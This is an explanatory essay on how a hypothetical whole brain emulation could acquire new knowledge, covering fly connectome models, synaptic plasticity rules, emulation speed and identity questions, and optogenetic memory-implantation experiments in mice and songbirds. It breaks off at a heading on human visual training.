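# Updating a whole brain emulation: new knowledge, personal identity and what is owed to a mind that can be edited

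## What a brain emulation is and the ways it could be updated

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain, as well as its outward behaviour. Making one is popularly called mind uploading. In the usual proposal, technicians preserve a brain, scan it finely enough to record its cells and their connections, and use the scan to build a program that thinks, remembers and acts as the brain's owner did. Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain.

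An emulation would still have things to learn, and it could study as people do. But everything it knew would be stored as numbers in a computer's memory, and anyone with access could copy or change those numbers, so it could also gain knowledge in ways a biological person can't. Each of these ways raises questions about what else changes along with the knowledge, whether the resulting mind is still the same person with the same values, and who had the right to decide on the change.

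### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level operations in software. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a system's outward results at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which reproduces only the results.

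Their formal version describes a system by its state x, its inputs I and its outputs O. The state changes at each step according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the outputs depend on the state, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs match within a tolerance. It emulates the first if it also follows the rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A brain model would probably fail a strict version of this test, because brains plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which a tiny initial difference keeps growing. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does only what the original might have done.

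*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will most likely invent an account of it, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This matters for updating because the diary model has no memory of the diarist's schooling to correct or extend.

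Zanichelli and colleagues require a model at the emulation end of their scale to have a complete and verified wiring diagram, several interacting systems of chemical signals, and plasticity, the rules by which activity changes the connections between neurons. They call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90% of the original's neurons. They separately measure how accurately a model predicts the original.

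Sandberg and Bostrom expected that engineers could build an emulation with little understanding of the brain as a whole. The engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts affect one another. If both were right, the emulation would be intelligent. If so, someone could run an emulated cardiologist without knowing which connections store a drug's dose.

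### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to produce a spike of its own. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses.

The parameters of an emulation are the stored numbers that fix how it responds and what it remembers. Fly models offer a simple example. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, gave each model neuron a voltage v that obeys

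τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

where g is the input arriving from other neurons, v₀ is a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and τ, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. When v passes −45 millivolts the neuron fires and resets. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses in it. The resting voltage, the threshold and the connection strengths are parameters. The values of v and g at a given instant belong to the network's momentary state, which changes all the time even when nothing is learned.

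### The state of the field in 2026

Researchers have complete maps of the central nervous system, or connectomes, for both a female and a male fruit fly, the most complex animal mapped this way. The female connectome appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. The male connectome, with more than 166,000 neurons, followed in *Cell* in September, according to ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*.

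In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. The announcement, which Human Progress reposted, presented the fly as a whole-brain emulation. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest system. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 neurons. A program then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and passes their activity to leg controllers already trained to imitate walking flies. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. Eon's staff chose the links between neurons and movements by hand. According to the account, plasticity and learning are largely missing, so the fly has almost no way to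 acquire knowledge.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) answered the video with a deliberately absurd model. They connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, to a virtual fly body. Random links carried signals from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory neurons. They placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and trained it by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, until the legs moved like those of real flies. Worms have no legs, so the chimera's realistic walking could hardly show that the model had captured the biology of either animal.

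*The digital sphinx* adds that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well in the worm's place. One reviewer, whose comments appear with the paper, pointed out that this comparison had not been run, and another that worm circuits do produce rhythms, which walking also needs. Neither objection undermines the narrower point that lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that the brain model behind it is faithful, especially where a trained component sits between the two. It is less clear how far this applies to Eon. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that Eon had also joined its parts by reinforcement learning, which differs from the company's own description, and Eon had not published the details. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

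Minnick and colleagues ran the kind of control that the dispute needed. Without any training, they connected the female fly's network to a virtual body by two fixed rules. They then compared this network with a rewired one in which every neuron kept its number of connections but changed partners. The fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources with the real wiring and 18% with the shuffled wiring. But Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the set-up and found that a hand-written rule did the steering, while the network supplied a single number, roughly how attractive the odour was. Minnick and colleagues also say that their rule does the steering, so the result is evidence about that number more than about navigation. In Muñoz Arias's own tests, the wiring of both flies produced reflexes, such as extending the proboscis to sugar and stiffening a leg against a push, but coordinated walking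 on six legs and stable flight never emerged without engineered help.

Minnick and colleagues also trained their simulated fly by letting one class of synapse weaken whenever an odour coincided with a punishment signal. The average strength of 8,377 connections fell from 0.513 to 0.138 millivolts. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. At first, the punishment signal alone weakened the synapses almost as much as pairing it with the odour did. Pairing made the difference only after the researchers reduced another class of synapse to 0.15 of its original strength. A wiring diagram that supports a behaviour may still need correction before an emulation built from it can learn properly.

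Mice and humans are much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain at one cubic millimetre, containing about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. The largest human reconstruction is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Computing power is less of an obstacle. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University with all 86 billion neurons, which covered about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of natural speed. But its wiring was guessed from a coarse MRI scan, and it had perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the real number of synapses.

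Eon aims to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a model based on a primate connectome on a ten-year horizon, and according to an Asimov Press essay, a running emulation of a human brain is plausible within a few decades. The essay's author is optimistic largely because mapping is getting cheaper. A 2023 estimate for a mouse connectome was up to 17 years and billions of dollars, and the author now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. But a map shows the connections and not their strengths, which have to be inferred, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider that problem unsolved. This is the critical gap for a person's memories, because much of what a brain has learned probably lies in those strengths.

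### An emulated physician

Suppose the gap closes, and a physician has her brain scanned at the end of a long career. Thirty years later, a hospital runs the stored scan as an emulation. She wakes with a clear memory of her last working day, but her medical knowledge is three decades out of date.

Recent medical history shows the size of the problem. A doctor whose knowledge stopped in 1996 would treat hepatitis C with interferon, which failed most patients, instead of the tablets that now cure nearly all of them. She might also recommend hormone therapy after menopause to protect the heart, a practice that a large American trial undermined in 2002. To catch up, she would have to learn new things and also give up false beliefs that she had good reason to hold.

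Her knowledge also includes different kinds of memory. She remembers facts, such as the normal range of potassium in the blood, and events, such as the night she missed a case of meningitis. She also has memory for skills, such as placing a needle in a vein by feel, which she might struggle to explain. The brain handles these kinds of memory partly through separate systems. People with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, can improve at a manual task over days of practice while forgetting that they ever practised. But the three kinds become connected over a working life. The physician may hold firmly to her rule about ordering a lumbar puncture because she remembers the patient she failed, so anyone who replaces the rule has to take that memory into account. An engram is the physical trace of a memory, usually a set of neurons and the connections among them.

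The stored record is a snapshot, meaning the complete state of the emulation at one moment, including its parameters and its activity. The hospital could start two emulations from the same snapshot. These two running minds, called branches, would remember the same medical school and the same last day of work, but they would begin to differ as soon as they saw different rooms.

The branches are exactly alike when they start, but there are still two of them, just as two copies of a textbook are two books. Philosophers use "numerical identity" to mean being one and the same individual, rather than being alike. On the ordinary view, a person at seventy is numerically identical to the child she once was, though she resembles that child very little. An update deliberately makes a mind less like its earlier self, and theories of personal identity disagree about when such a change would end one person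 and begin another. Sandberg and Bostrom's last success level is a "personal identity emulation", which continues the original person, but they did not examine it.

### Routes to an update

The most familiar route is learning by experience. The physician reads the journals, follows younger colleagues on their rounds and practises on simulated patients, and the emulation's plasticity lets her learn as her brain's once did. How long this takes depends on the computer's speed, because subjective time, the time the emulation lives through, can pass faster or slower than clock time. A three-year residency would take eleven days at a hundred times natural speed and 360 years at the speed of the Fudan simulation.

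In a direct edit, engineers set the emulation's parameters from outside. They work out which connections carry the belief that hormone therapy protects the heart, calculate new strengths for those connections and write them in. The physician then holds the current view without having read or heard anything in its favour. The method depends on locating the belief, and engineers can have a working emulation without knowing where its beliefs are stored.

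Retraining avoids the search for the right connections to change. An engineer chooses a target, such as the correct answers to a current licensing examination, and an algorithm adjusts many parameters in small steps, wherever in the network they lie, until the physician's answers match. Some of the connections it changes may also support her memory of a patient or her patience with a frightened one, so retraining risks side effects, meaning changes beyond the target.

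Engineers could instead leave her existing parameters alone and add a module. This could be anything from a medical database that she consults as a doctor consults a phone to an artificial network that is joined to her neurons and whose contents come to mind as her memories do. At some point in that range, she would know the information rather than look it up.

The hospital could also train a copy. It would start a branch from the snapshot and send it through the residency while the original kept running or stayed paused. The trained branch could then take over the job, which leaves the question of what happens to the untrained original. Or the hospital could try to merge the two by transferring the changes from the branch's training into the original. If one branch had studied oncology and another cardiology, only a merger would give a single physician both specialties.

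### Consciousness and moral status

Questions about the physician's consent and what the hospital owes her have their full weight only if we assume that a faithful emulation is, or may be, conscious and that it therefore has moral status. Having moral status means that its interests count for its own sake.

The first depends on multiple realizability, the view that different physical systems can have the same mental state. The philosopher John Searle denied in 1980 that running the right program is enough, and observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Defenders of emulation answer that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that minds are more like calculations than like rainstorms. David Chalmers supports them with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. If the devices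 could not support consciousness, her experience would have to fade or vanish without her noticing, which seems implausible. Integrated information theory, associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a different reason for doubt. It holds that consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, so an ordinary computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran. Other sceptics think consciousness depends on the chemistry of a body that keeps itself alive.

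Experiments may not show which of these views is right. An emulation reproduces the causes of a person's speech, including whatever makes her say that she is in pain, so the emulated physician would report the same feelings whether or not she had any. Sandberg and Bostrom, however, thought that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability.

Philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness gives an emulation moral status. Those who base moral status on the capacity to suffer would ask whether a conscious emulation has that capacity. Those who base it on membership of the human species, or on human relationships, might exclude the physician even if she were conscious. If moral status depends on rational agency instead, she might have it without being conscious. Another dispute is over how much the mere possibility of moral status should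 count. A real chance that she can suffer seems reason enough for the hospital to treat her with some care. A critic can reply that emulations are easy to copy, and that if each copy counts even slightly, enough copies could outweigh the claims of everyone now alive.

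## Learning from experience inside a running emulation

The physician could catch up on thirty years of medicine by studying, as her colleagues did while she was in storage. A good enough scan would record the strength of every connection in her brain when it was preserved, and she could remember her old life from that alone. To learn anything new, she would also need the rules by which those strengths change, which engineers would have to program into the emulation.

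### Recall with fixed connections

Suppose the engineers reproduced every connection correctly but left its strength fixed. Signals would still travel through the network, so she could recognise her old hospital, explain how the kidneys regulate potassium and take a patient's history. She could keep the patient's name in mind for a while, because a group of neurons can hold information by continuing to fire, but she would forget it once that firing stopped.

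The nearest human case is Henry Molaison, known during his lifetime as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could talk sensibly and describe his childhood, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. He could still learn some skills. In a test by the psychologist Brenda Milner, he got better over three days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. An emulation with entirely fixed connections would be worse off than Molaison, because it couldn't learn new skills either.

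The computer scientist David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposed a very large project to upload human minds before 2040. In an online discussion of the plan, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), he wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

Participants disagreed about how much such a mind could still do. One imagined scanning an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist just before the exam and running the scan without plasticity, and guessed that it would do about as well as the original. Another replied that it might get a decent score, since the contestant had done most of the learning in the months before, but that it could never become good at a subject it had not known when scanned. The physician has to master new subjects. With fixed connections, she could read a current guideline at the start of each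 consultation, much as people with amnesia rely on notebooks, but she would not remember having read it before.

### How far existing models fall short

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models by their plasticity, meaning how much their connections can change. In the lowest grade, connections are static. The next grades add short-term changes, then more extensive changes that depend on the timing of spikes. In the highest grade, "full dynamic plasticity", connections grow and disappear as well as changing in strength. Their table places this grade at the level of a minimal brain emulation. They also grade models by whether they can go on learning for seconds, days or years, and a medical residency would require years.

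The shorter definition on the *State of Brain Emulation 2025* website covers neurons, wiring, cell types and spike timing, but omits plasticity. An emulated physician who forgot every patient she met could therefore count as a successful emulation. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* criticises the project's minimum for apparently not requiring plasticity. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025), a co-author of the report, does include complete growth and pruning of connections in what he calls a biologically faithful emulation.

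No existing model would satisfy the longer one. The nematode worm learns to approach smells that it has met with food. OpenWorm, which has been simulating the worm since 2011, can reproduce basic crawling, but learning is still a future goal. In mammals, according to *Event-based update of synapses in voltage-based learning rules* (2020), large models of the cortex had until then used only static connections. The paper supplied efficient code for two learning rules so that such models could learn. Neuroscientists have since run long-term plasticity in a detailed cortical model with nearly 190,000 neurons, but most network models still don't let connections appear or vanish. The model in *A dynamic connectome supports the emergence of stable computational function of neural circuits through reward-based learning* (2017) is an exception. It rewires itself while it learns from reward. Much of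 this work still needs funding. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) classes plasticity as exploratory technology, among projects costing $10 million or more.

### One synapse, step by step

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a more exact version, in which the order of the two spikes and the gap between them determine the change. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. The change in the synapse's strength, Δw, is then

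Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt is negative

A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes, and the time constants τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the gap between spikes widens. The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires first, because it may have contributed to the other's spike, and weakens if it fires second, because it can't have contributed.

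Suppose a synapse has a strength of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a maximum change of 0.01 per pairing and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds after the sending neuron, the strength rises by 0.01 × e^(−10/20), or about 0.006, to 0.506. With a gap of 40 milliseconds, it would rise by only about 0.001. A single pairing has very little effect. Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo, who measured the timing effect in cultured neurons in 1998, repeated each pairing sixty times, once a second. In this example, sixty pairings with the 10-millisecond gap would add about 0.36.

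The timing rule is unstable on its own. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more readily, which produces more of the pairings that strengthen the synapse. Brains counter this with slower processes that scale a neuron's synapses up or down to keep its average activity steady. An emulation with the right timing rule but the wrong scaling could run normally at first and later drift into something like a seizure, or fall silent.

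Changes in a connection can depend on more than spike timing. One of the two rules in the 2020 code, published by Claudia Clopath and colleagues in 2010, also uses the receiving neuron's voltage. The Transmitter has reported on a study in which Hebb's principle failed to explain how connections in the hippocampus changed as mice learned to navigate a virtual environment. Other experiments on the hippocampus have found a form of plasticity that links events several seconds apart and can take effect after a single experience. That form would suit the physician's memory of one night with one patient. An emulation with only the millisecond rule might learn habits through repetition but have trouble remembering what happened the day before.

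### Reward signals and sleep

Neurons fire in close succession all day, and a brain that stored every coincidence would fill with noise. Neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the behaviour of many neurons at once, help determine which coincidences leave a lasting trace. Dopamine, the best studied of these, tends to rise when an outcome is better than expected and dip when it is worse.

Modellers usually represent dopamine's effect with an eligibility trace, a temporary mark that the pairing of spikes leaves at the synapse. The strength changes only if dopamine arrives before the mark fades. In a simple version, the final change is the amount from the timing rule multiplied by e^(−s/τ), for a delay of s seconds, and by the size of the dopamine signal. If the mark's time constant, τ, is one second and a standard pulse of dopamine arrives one second after the pairing, the 0.006 from the example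 becomes about 0.002. With no dopamine, it becomes zero. The window is also short in real tissue. Sho Yagishita and colleagues found in 2014, in slices of mouse brain, that dopamine enlarged the receiving side of recently active synapses only if it came within about two seconds.

If the emulated physician reads an X-ray, makes a diagnosis and immediately learns that she was right, this mechanism can strengthen the connections that led to the diagnosis. An emulation without neuromodulators would lack this way of telling a good guess from a bad one. Brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, according to the January 2026 summary *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*.

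A strengthened synapse will also weaken again unless the cell stabilises it, which takes hours and often requires new proteins. Over days and weeks, the memory comes to depend less on the hippocampus, which learns quickly, and more on the cortex, which learns slowly. Much of this consolidation happens in sleep. When a rat sleeps after exploring a maze, neurons in its hippocampus fire again in the same order as on the route, but several times faster. Rats learned mazes more slowly when experimenters interrupted the bursts of activity that carry this replay.

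One influential explanation for having two systems is that a cortex that learned quickly would overwrite what it had already stored. Replay lets the cortex absorb new cases gradually, mixed in with old ones. The physician has forty years of experience to protect, so her engineers would have good reason to emulate sleep too, and she would then get tired. They could perhaps switch off the tiredness, but if they also cut the replay, she might lose much of what she had studied that day.

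### Ten thousand hours of study

A three-year medical residency at 65 hours a week takes about 10,000 hours. An emulation running at 1,000 times natural speed could work through them in ten hours of clock time, but it would still experience every hour. If it studied for 16 hours a day and slept for the other eight, the residency would take 625 subjective days, or 15 hours of clock time. With a more humane eight hours of study a day, it would take nearly three and a half subjective years, or 30 hours of clock time.

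Present machines are far from able to run a learning emulation at 1,000 times natural speed. The human-scale simulation that ran 120 times slower than natural speed used about 14,000 graphics processors, and according to Schons, the speed of the links between them limited it. Reaching 1,000 times natural speed would mean running 120,000 times faster than that simulation while also adding plasticity. One sceptic in the discussion of Dalrymple's plan guessed that continuous learning alone would multiply the computing load by about five.

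The difference in speed would also isolate the physician from everyone outside. If a colleague took one minute to answer a question, she would wait almost 17 hours. If a supervisor took one second to confirm her diagnosis, more than a quarter of an hour would pass for her, and the eligibility traces would have faded long before. Her teachers and patients would therefore have to run at her speed, as other emulations or as software. She could slow down to talk to her family, but an hour's visit would take an hour of the hospital's time, in which she could have done six weeks of training.

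We can only guess how well a mind would bear this. The sceptic also thought that an emulation would need the illusion of a body and a stimulating world to stay sane. Another participant called that an overstatement, because people who lose almost all movement and feeling are unhappy about it but remain sane and able to communicate. The sceptic conceded the point but noted that few of those people have also lost sight and hearing. A virtual teaching hospital would presumably provide both, but prisoners in solitary confinement can also see and hear, and many of them deteriorate badly. The training therefore seems to require company and variety. At eight hours of study a day, the hospital would have to supply more than three years of them in 30 hours of real time.

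In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson argued that minds gradually lose flexibility with subjective age, even when their hardware never wears out. He compared them to large software systems, which become harder to modify as changes accumulate. In the economy he imagined, older emulations eventually retire and younger copies replace them.

People get slower at unfamiliar problems from early adulthood on, while their vocabulary and general knowledge keep growing. But their cells age over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the slowing comes from experience itself. In theory, experience could contribute. A synapse that changes easily also loses stored memories easily, and in some models each reinforcement makes a synapse more resistant to later change, which protects old memories but leaves less room for new ones. Three extra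 years would probably have little effect on a physician who has already lived for seventy. But if the hospital retrained her this way every few years, she could reach a subjective age that no human mind has reached, and nobody knows how well she would learn then.

### Whether a scan is enough

Researchers disagree about whether scanning a brain and measuring its cells would be enough to produce working plasticity, or whether they would first have to understand how the brain learns. Hanson, like Sandberg and Bostrom, expects that joining good models of the brain's parts would be enough. He argues that evolution designed the brain to process signals, so the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work on this basis.

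Cochlear implants are a less helpful comparison for learning than for perception. Someone with an implant often needs months to make sense of the sound, and the adaptation happens in their living brain, which an emulation does not have.

Dalrymple argued that people react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse far, so rapid thought must depend on electrical activity at cell membranes and on synapses. He concluded that a scan would have to measure the proteins in those membranes. He put the chance that this would block the project at about 70%, and the chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would block it at about 30%. Several readers objected that most of what matters about a mind takes longer than a three-second reaction. One pointed out that some learning in the nematode worm happens over hours, in protein circuits inside single neurons. Dalrymple concedes much of this by admitting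 that his uploads probably couldn't learn.

Steven Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) collects cases, several of them about learning, in which a model built cell by cell would probably go wrong. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Byrnes cites work that traced this to neurons in which a new taste sets off two molecular processes. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one ends at about three hours and the other at about eight. A laboratory that tested those neurons for a few seconds at a time would collect data that made no sense. Many receptors act by starting chemical cascades inside the cell, and some of these cascades alter the plasticity rules. Neurons can also store information through changes in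 which genes are active. Byrnes thinks most human learning happens at synapses, but he doubts that an emulation could leave the genes out and still behave correctly.

Byrnes argues more broadly that someone who assembles a brain without knowing what its parts are for will struggle to find mistakes when the simulation fails, because they don't know what each part should do. Researchers needed about two decades to explain how certain oxytocin-releasing neurons fire in synchronised bursts during suckling, even though they knew which behaviour they were trying to reproduce. Byrnes would therefore work out the brain's learning algorithms and write them as readable code before loading in the connection strengths measured from a particular person. He agrees with his opponents that the first step is a complete map of a human brain.

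Some commenters questioned whether anyone needs the biology in such detail. One, who had worked on what a workshop called "lo-fi uploading", suggested recording a mouse's behaviour and surroundings very thoroughly and training an artificial network until it behaved as the mouse did. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* makes a related proposal to train a separate network for each brain region, using data from that region and coarse recordings of the whole brain. Training networks like these may be easier than decoding every cascade, but it is a poor way to get human learning in particular. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an emulation that is just like a person for thirty seconds and slowly diverges as its machine-made learning rules take effect. Another commenter worried that any high-level copy might miss something subtle without anyone being able to tell.

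Byrnes also cited the failure to emulate the nematode worm after years of effort. When questioned, he conceded that this was weaker evidence than it looked, because Dalrymple had worked on the worm himself and remained hopeful. The examples about learning are harder to dismiss. The two men disagree less about learning than the debate suggests, since neither expects a scan made with present methods to produce a mind that learns.

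Synaptic strengths differ from person to person, but the rules that change them are probably much the same in everyone. This helps the optimists, though the discussion largely passed over it, because scientists could work out the rules in living tissue and apply them to any scan, even one made decades earlier. The old scan would still have to contain whatever the rules act on, such as the chemical state that makes one synapse easier to change than its neighbour. If the technicians who preserved the physician didn't record that, later discoveries might not recover it.

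Tests of memory would not reveal an error in the rules. On her first day the physician could answer every question about her past correctly, because the answers depend on strengths that the scan had captured. The fault would appear only as she learned. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a simulated brain could not behave indistinguishably from the original, but note that the processes involved last anywhere from less than a millisecond to years. Dalrymple suggested starting with organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, whose activity researchers could record before scanning them. To check plasticity, researchers would have to stimulate living tissue and its emulation in the same way for weeks and compare the changes. The comparison is less direct for a whole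 animal. Scanning at this resolution destroys the brain, so a mouse can't go on learning beside its own emulation, and researchers would have to compare the emulation with other mice.

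## Experiments that write memories into living brains

Neuroscientists have made animals and people learn things without the experience that normally teaches them. These experiments are the closest existing equivalent to a direct edit. In most of them, the experimenters made chosen neurons fire and relied on the brain's own plasticity to change the connections, rather than setting the strengths of synapses themselves. Their methods would therefore carry over only to an emulation that could already learn.

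### A false fear memory in mice

Many of these experiments use optogenetics. Researchers add a gene for a light-sensitive protein to certain neurons, then make those neurons fire by shining light on them through an optical fibre. To target a single memory, they need the protein only in the neurons that took part in forming it, so they link the gene to one that switches on when a neuron has just been very active. A drug in the animal's food blocks this labelling except while the memory is being formed.

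Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, used this method to make mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. They took the mice off the drug and let them explore box A. Neurons that were active there in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, began to make the protein. The next day, with the drug back in their food, the mice received foot shocks in a different box, B, while light reactivated the neurons from box A. When the mice returned to box A they froze, as frightened mice do, but they did not freeze in an unfamiliar third box.

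The first experiment compared eight of these mice with six controls that lacked the light-sensitive protein. A second compared eleven mice with twelve such controls and with nine that had the protein but received no light during the shocks. Only the eleven became more afraid of box A. When the researchers labelled the neurons for the third box instead, the mice feared that box and not A. The light also brought the memory back in a fourth box, where mice with the false memory froze about 25% of the time while the light was on. The controls did not react to the light.

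The experiment linked the mice's existing memory of box A to real shocks. These mice were also less afraid of box B, where they had actually received the shocks, than mice that had received no light. The memories of the two boxes seem to have competed for association with the same shocks, which left both fear memories weaker than an ordinary one.

The same procedure failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. Two different boxes activated groups of neurons that overlapped by about 1% in the dentate gyrus but by 30% in CA1. Ramirez and colleagues suggested that CA1 distinguishes places partly by the timing of its spikes, and that a flash that fires all the labelled neurons together would destroy this timing. An earlier study had labelled active neurons across the whole forebrain and reactivated them for much longer with a drug. Its mice didn't become afraid of either box on its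 own, and showed fear only when the shock box was combined with the artificial activity.

*Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders* (2026) treats such experiments as direct evidence that particular groups of neurons encode particular memories. The evidence is good for the dentate gyrus, but the groups may change over time. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), the growth of new neurons in adult mice gradually makes engrams there less specific, and the animals begin to confuse similar places. The same review lists an experiment in which light restored memories from infancy that adult mice had apparently lost. Engineers who wanted to change something the physician learned at medical school could not assume that it still depended on the neurons that first stored it.

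### An odour memory without the odour

Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, went further and replaced both halves of the association. They used smell because its wiring is unusually orderly. Neurons with the same type of odour receptor send their fibres to the same small cluster, called a glomerulus. Acetophenone, which smells of cherry blossom, activates the M72 glomerulus and some others.

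The researchers first replaced only the smell, giving mice ten sessions of light on M72, each lasting ten seconds and ending with a foot shock. The mice then chose between a side of a box that smelled of acetophenone and a side that smelled of carvone, which doesn't activate M72. The eighteen trained mice avoided acetophenone, on average by about 1.25 times the standard deviation between animals. Comparison groups of eight mice each, which received either the light alone or the light and the shock at separate times, did not learn the aversion.

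As Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* pointed out, the shock in this first version was still real. The researchers then replaced it with light stimulation of a pathway into the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that helps mark events as good or bad. Twelve mice that received the two kinds of stimulation together later avoided acetophenone, unlike eight that received them separately. When the researchers instead stimulated a reward-signalling pathway into the same region, ten mice came to prefer the smell, compared with ten that received unpaired stimulation.

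The artificial memory seems to have worked much like a natural one. Both depended on the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in fear and reward. Vetere and colleagues also compared activity across 18 brain regions during recall and found a correlation of 0.77 between mice with real and artificial memories. But the correlation was 0.80 in mice that had no fear to recall because they had received only the smell or only the light in training. Most of the resemblance may therefore come from how the brain processes a smell.

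*Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food and obesity* (2025), from another laboratory, supports the central result. Researchers paired light on a related glomerulus, M71, with food, and the mice came to prefer acetophenone. Controls without the light-sensitive protein showed no preference.

These mice formed an attitude to a smell without the experiences that would normally produce it. The researchers could create that attitude because they already knew what activity in the glomerulus represented. Nobody knows which activity represents the idea of hormone therapy, or any other concept in the physician's mind.

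### The length of a syllable

A young male zebra finch memorises his father's song and then practises until he can reproduce it. In 2019, Wenchan Zhao, Todd Roberts and colleagues tested whether they could supply part of the song themselves. In TheScienceBreaker's *How Does Memory Guide Learning?*, Zhao and Roberts describe how they made a pathway between the birds' hearing and song-production systems sensitive to light, then activated it with either long or short pulses. Birds given long pulses grew up to sing abnormally long syllables, and those given short pulses sang abnormally short ones.

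According to Optics and Photonics News' *Teaching Birds a Song—with Light*, the stimulation took only two days, in birds that had never heard an adult sing. But Roberts said in UT Southwestern's *Implanted memories teach birds a song* (2019) that the team had taught "just the duration of syllables", and that pitch and order probably depend on other circuits. Arthur Leblois, who studies the brain basis of birdsong, wrote in Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Comment on article “Inception of memories that guide vocal learning in the songbird”* that it was still open whether this pathway carried any other feature of the song. The light gave the birds a target duration for syllables, but they still had to learn to produce it through practice, as they normally would.

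*Finding the Engram*, Zhao's dissertation, adds that when birds had the light and a live tutor at the same time, they took their timing from the light. Zhao suggests that the pathway may override other sources of timing, or that it may be the only route by which a bird can learn timing. Destroying the neurons in the pathway before a young bird met a tutor prevented it from learning his song, but destroying them afterwards made no difference. The memory must therefore end up somewhere beyond the pathway, and the researchers did not know where. They could still write it because the bird's own brain put it in the right place, whereas an engineer who set synapses directly would have to know where it belonged.

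Adult zebra finches do not normally add syllables to their song. In *Disinhibition enables vocal repertoire expansion after a critical period* (2024), researchers silenced inhibitory neurons in the song-production area of six adults while the birds listened to a new song 200 times a day for four weeks. The treated birds began to sing new elements; four other birds served as controls. The treated birds still learned by listening, so this is closer to restoring a young bird's plasticity than to writing a memory. It may nevertheless be a more useful model for the physician than the light pulses. If forty years of practice have made her slow to learn, engineers could loosen the limits on her plasticity while she studies, without having to work out how her brain represents medicine.

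### Training human vision through a scanner

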